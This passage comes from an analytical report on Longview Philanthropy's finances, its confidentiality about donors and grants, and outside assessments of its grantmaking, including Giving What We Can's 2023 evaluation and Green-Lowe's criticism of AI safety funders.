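The charity's finances support that reading. Kindora shows $21.2 million, $15.6 million and $12.7 million without labels, and these fit the charity's income, spending and total assets for 2025. The charity started that year with $6.7 million in net assets. Adding $21.2 million and subtracting $15.6 million leaves $12.3 million in net assets, slightly less than $12.7 million in total assets, as expected for a charity with few debts. But Kindora also misnames the tax form, so the year and these labels are strong but unconfirmed inferences.

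If $15.6 million was the charity's entire spending, including salaries, then at least $34 million of the $50 million must have moved some other way or been counted before anyone paid it. Direct gifts probably make up the largest part of the difference, because Longview mainly advises major donors. The UK company may also have made grants, which it does not have to list.

Grants abroad explain some of the gap between the $6.2 million and the charity's total spending. In 2024, about two thirds of the charity's $1.35 million in grants went to unnamed European recipients. The Frontier AI Fund's payments also suggest that the American list is incomplete. The fund had paid out $11.1 million by September 2025. Even if every grant the charity made in 2024 came from this fund, at least $3.5 million of the fund's payments are missing from the American grants listed for the two years.

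Partners may also make payments. Longview listed a $210,000 grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American institute, among the Emerging Challenges Fund's 2024 grants, but the US charity's return for that year does not include it. The fund's report lists $150,000 for the Horizon Institute, while the return lists $116,285. Giving What We Can or Longview's UK company may have paid the rest, or the payments may have fallen in different years.

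The American grant list covers only one of the ways money reaches recipients, and probably a minor one. The 12% figure is therefore not evidence that Longview overstated its total, but the return cannot confirm the $50 million either. To confirm it, an outsider would need a list of the direct gifts, the grants abroad and the UK company's grants.

### The case for and against confidentiality

Longview said in November 2025 that keeping private-fund reports confidential let the funds support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". This reason concerns its grants more than its donors. Publicity could plausibly damage some of this work, such as unofficial talks between experts from rival governments, although Longview published its $50,000 grant to Pacific Forum for US–China talks.

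Secrecy may also make Longview's advice more candid. Its reports include the best case against each grant, and its investigations cover the strengths and weaknesses of the people in charge. Publishing these judgements could embarrass organisations that Longview wants to help, and staff might leave out their most serious doubts if they knew the grantee would read them.

Longview has given no comparable public reason for withholding donors' names, but several are likely. Wealthy people who give openly attract requests for money, and those who fund work on nuclear weapons or AI regulation may also fear political attacks. An adviser that named clients without their consent would probably lose them, and they might stop donating.

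The main drawback is that outsiders have to trust Longview's account of its own results. They cannot count most of the grants that make up the $50 million or see how many failed. Townsend (2023) acknowledged in *Evaluation report* that even Giving What We Can's evaluators saw some material only in anonymised form. Other funders may also struggle to tell which organisations already have enough money.

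Anonymity matters more when the money funds efforts to influence governments. An investor in an AI company could follow Longview's advice and pay for research on how to regulate that company's competitors. If the money came from a donor-advised fund, lawmakers reading the research might have no way to discover the connection. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out from public records.

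Longview could publish more recipients without naming any donors. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, publishes the recipients, dates and amounts of donations that outside philanthropists made on its fund managers' advice. One entry is a gift of $2,504,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in January 2024. Longview could publish a similar list after a delay of a year or two and leave out projects that publicity would harm. People who know the field might still guess who made the largest gifts, so some donors would probably object.

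## How outsiders have assessed Longview's openness and grantmaking

The most detailed outside assessment of Longview comes from Giving What We Can, whose researchers read confidential grant files in 2023. Most other published criticism comes from members of the effective altruism movement, writing on its forums. These assessors looked at different things. A grantmaker can choose good grants while publishing little, or keep its donors well informed while telling the public almost nothing, so a good assessment of its grant choices, donor communication or public disclosure is weak evidence about the other two.

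### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can reviewed evaluators to decide whose recommendations it could safely pass on to its donors. It asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they would consider relying on after a favourable review, and six named Longview. Michael Townsend, a researcher there, wrote the resulting report with extensive input from a colleague, Sjir Hoeijmakers. The team spent about ten working days on each organisation it reviewed that year, including planning and correspondence.

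The researchers assessed the Emerging Challenges Fund, but they also looked at Longview's other grants because donations to the fund often freed up money for those grants.

| Material | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|
| Several of the fund's grants | Almost the full internal case |
| The fund's remaining grants | What Longview had told donors |
| Six other Longview grants or investigations | Some or all of the reasoning, with follow-up documents for several |
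| Procedures | Internal guide, questionnaires for grantees, annotated list of advisers |

Townsend concluded that Longview had "solid grantmaking processes" and generally followed them. Staff worked from a standard template, consulted outside experts and wrote down the case against each grant. They then ranked the options informally and funded the best.

Townsend described two grants in detail without naming the recipients. For one, made by the Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview consulted two well-qualified advisers, took references and made some of the money depend on first-year performance. Townsend looked for flaws in the reasoning and found no serious ones, but lacked the technical knowledge to check most of the key premises, so the review is better evidence that Longview reasoned carefully than that the grant was good.

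The other was an older grant from outside the fund, and for this one Townsend could check the results. Longview had forecast the grantee's performance on several measures, and public information showed that the grantee had matched or beaten those forecasts. One success is weak evidence about a whole portfolio, particularly when Longview controlled access to the files.

Townsend also found that some investigations were less thorough than others. At least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. The file on the older grant contained nothing negative about the people involved, which Townsend thought suggested a lack of balance. There was plenty of evidence that Longview coordinated well with other funders, but most of it was indirect.

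Giving What We Can recommended the fund alongside the Long-Term Future Fund, which is run by EA Funds, another effective altruism organisation. Townsend thought Longview's procedures needed less improvement than the other fund's but could not say which fund would do more good with an extra dollar. Giving What We Can recommended both partly because Townsend knew of no clearly better option. Few funds in this field took money from ordinary donors, and Giving What We Can had not yet examined a competing fund at Founders Pledge.

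Townsend was more critical of the fund's public reports. Almost every internal file on its grants discussed possible downsides, but the reports left them out. Giving What We Can had written the reports, and Townsend accepted much of the blame. The Long-Term Future Fund published less overall but gave a more balanced account of its grants. Townsend urged Longview, which was about to take over the reports, to include more of the case against each grant. When Longview introduced its 2024 report, it promised a summary of each project, an explanation of how the project would help and the host organisation's track record, but did not mention objections.

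The researchers noticed that the documents Longview sent donors generally covered fewer considerations than its internal files, though they did not assess openness to donors separately. The omissions could be sensible editing, but they mean that a donor who reads Longview's case for a grant may not see everything its staff weighed.

### How independent the evaluators were

Giving What We Can was reviewing a fund that it had proposed in 2022. It had also asked Longview to choose the grants and written the launch announcement. It and Longview both belonged to Effective Ventures at the time. Townsend disclosed all of this. Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications. It also sought comments on a draft from staff at Founders Pledge and Effective Giving, another adviser to donors.

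These steps helped, but Giving What We Can was still evaluating a fund that had been its own idea. Townsend saw it as a strength that the fund's aims matched those of Giving What We Can's new Risks and Resilience Fund, but this was to be expected because Giving What We Can had shaped both.

Longview and Giving What We Can also had major funders in common, which Townsend did not list as a conflict. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, said in December 2022 that its largest funders so far were Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. He was answering questions under Ludwig's *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* (2022), a forum post about Effective Ventures. The same two funders made Longview's largest known awards.

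None of this shows that the verdict was wrong, and Townsend's willingness to criticise Giving What We Can's own reports counts in the evaluation's favour. But Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* presents its reviews as the first independent ones of their kind, which overstates how independent this one was.

### Later reviews

The 2023 verdict led to substantial funding for Longview's fund. Payments to the Emerging Challenges Fund listed on Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page total roughly $1.1 million from early 2024 to June 2026, after converting pounds and euros. That is nearly a third of the roughly $3.5 million Longview's fund had granted when Longview announced the fund's closure.

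Giving What We Can never updated its 2023 evaluation of the fund. Its forum post *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed the fund among its next priorities because the last evaluation was from 2023, but Longview then closed the fund. By then, the 2023 findings were a poor guide to Longview's work, because the Frontier AI Fund had started raising money a year after the evaluation and most of the AI team had joined after that.

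The evaluation also left out Longview's main business. Giving What We Can states on its page *Longview Philanthropy* that it has not evaluated Longview "in any other capacity" than as a grantmaker. No independent body appears to have published a review of Longview's advice to wealthy donors or of any of its private funds.

Giving What We Can has since started evaluating another of Longview's funds, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It approached eight candidates in 2026, and only this fund was available and ready. The researchers aimed to have results by December, but none seem to have appeared by the start of that month. A favourable result would probably bring the fund a recommendation, which it now lacks, and a share of the Risks and Resilience Fund's money.

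### The 2022 criticism of Effective Ventures

Ludwig, a member of the German effective altruism association, published *Bad Omens* a month after FTX went bankrupt. The post mainly criticized Effective Ventures, whose single board had authority over many supposedly separate projects. Only two of its complaints directly concerned Longview. Ludwig objected that Giving What We Can recommended Longview's fund without disclosing that both belonged to Effective Ventures, and that the fund did not publish its spending.

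Both complaints were largely mistaken. A researcher at Giving What We Can replied that the group disclosed the connection on a page about the evaluators it trusted. The fund, then four months old, had promised regular reports at its launch, and the first would come out that day. Ludwig corrected the post and wrote that the reply had increased their trust in both Giving What We Can and Effective Ventures.

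Another forum user pointed out that donors choosing from the list of recommendations would still not see the disclosure, because it was on a different page. Giving What We Can later described its part in creating the fund on the fund's donation page, *Longview Philanthropy*.

Ludwig also wanted Effective Ventures broken up, starting with the projects that handed out or received grants. Defenders of the arrangement answered that it spared small projects the work of running their own legal, payroll and accounting departments. Freeman estimated that many of the ways Giving What We Can could leave would set it back by one to two years.

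The break-up happened anyway, although the trustees decided on it only after FTX's collapse had led to a regulator's inquiry. In its latest annual report, EV UK (2025) said it did not intend to take on new projects and expected to wind down in 2026 or later. The separation meant that Longview no longer had the shared board that worried Ludwig. Ludwig also wanted greater transparency, but Longview's published accounts in Britain became less detailed.

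Ludwig was testing governance and openness to the public. The post contains no assessment of whether Longview's grants were any good.

### A rejected applicant's criticism

Jason Green-Lowe made a more searching criticism of Longview's methods in June 2025, in the last two posts of *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that stopped operating for lack of money after Longview and other funders turned it down. This gave Green-Lowe first-hand knowledge of how Longview treats applicants, but also an obvious reason to think Longview had chosen badly.

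Most of the argument concerned five large AI safety funders as a group. Green-Lowe believed they backed too much research and too little political advocacy because researchers dominated their staff. Using LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political advocacy experience. The count involved a good deal of judgement. For instance, Green-Lowe counted someone with a few years of political work as half an expert, and someone with about a year as 15% of one. The totals also combine all five funders, so they cannot be used to compare Longview with the other four.

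Green-Lowe also found almost nobody on the funders' AI teams who had made grants at a conventional foundation. Longview's Carl Robichaud had that experience, having led nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade. Green-Lowe acknowledged this and urged Longview's AI team to draw on it. The team may already have done so to some extent, since Longview names Robichaud as one of four managers of the Emerging Challenges Fund, which made both AI and nuclear grants.

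Much of that fund's 2024 money went to European groups working on AI rules, which is also some evidence against a general bias towards research. However, Green-Lowe's complaint was mainly about American policy, and one small public fund's grants don't show what Longview's larger donors were paying for.

The criticism specific to Longview was about how it explained its decisions. In its rejection email, Longview said that the Center was doing good work, but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. It gave no score and identified no weakness. Its website listed questions it asks about grants, but an applicant could not tell which mattered most. Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring guides like those used for American homelessness programmes, with points for specific achievements. Grantmakers could still overrule the score if they explained why.

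Townsend contradicts part of this, finding that Longview did have a template and a procedure for comparing grants, even if applicants never saw the results. Both assessors agree that Longview had no common measure of a grant's benefits and no fixed standard that a grant had to meet, but they disagree about whether this matters.

Longview persuaded Townsend that it didn't need a formal standard because it made few enough grants to compare them directly. It said it would reconsider if the number grew. The number has probably grown a great deal, since Longview reported supporting more than 50 projects in 2025, the year its AI grantmaking team tripled in size. Without written standards, these comparisons are harder to keep consistent when more people make them, so Green-Lowe's proposal looks stronger now than it would have in 2023. Longview may have adopted something similar since, but it has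 not said so publicly.

Neither assessor learned much about how Longview turns down proposals. Townsend saw only one proposal that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined to fund, while Green-Lowe had only the correspondence about the Center's own application. Nobody outside Longview has been able to compare the projects it backed with a fair sample of those it rejected, which would be one of the better tests of its judgement.

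Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders a week before publication, and several of them corrected factual errors. One unnamed grantmaker objected that applicants would game published targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a good scoring guide could also measure the quality of the meetings. Longview does not appear to have responded publicly.

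In the posts, Green-Lowe mainly tested Longview's openness to applicants rather than to donors or the public, and did not examine any grants Longview had made.

### Ratings, press and political scrutiny

No charity rater, watchdog, journalist or legislator appears to have published a detailed assessment of Longview's grantmaking. Fortune's 2022 coverage of Longview, for instance, was about FTX's money.

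A conventional charity rating of Longview would be of limited use. Raters often compare a charity's administrative costs with its spending on programmes, but this ratio would miss the gifts donors make directly. They may also check for independent directors and a conflict-of-interest policy. Longview's US charity reports having both, so it could score well without revealing anything about its private funds.

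Open Philanthropy probably knows more about Longview's performance than any other outsider because it has paid for much of Longview's work. In its three-sentence public description of the October 2024 grant, Open Philanthropy explains what the money is for and what Longview does, but not how well Longview does it. The size of the grant implies confidence, though Open Philanthropy already shares many of Longview's priorities.
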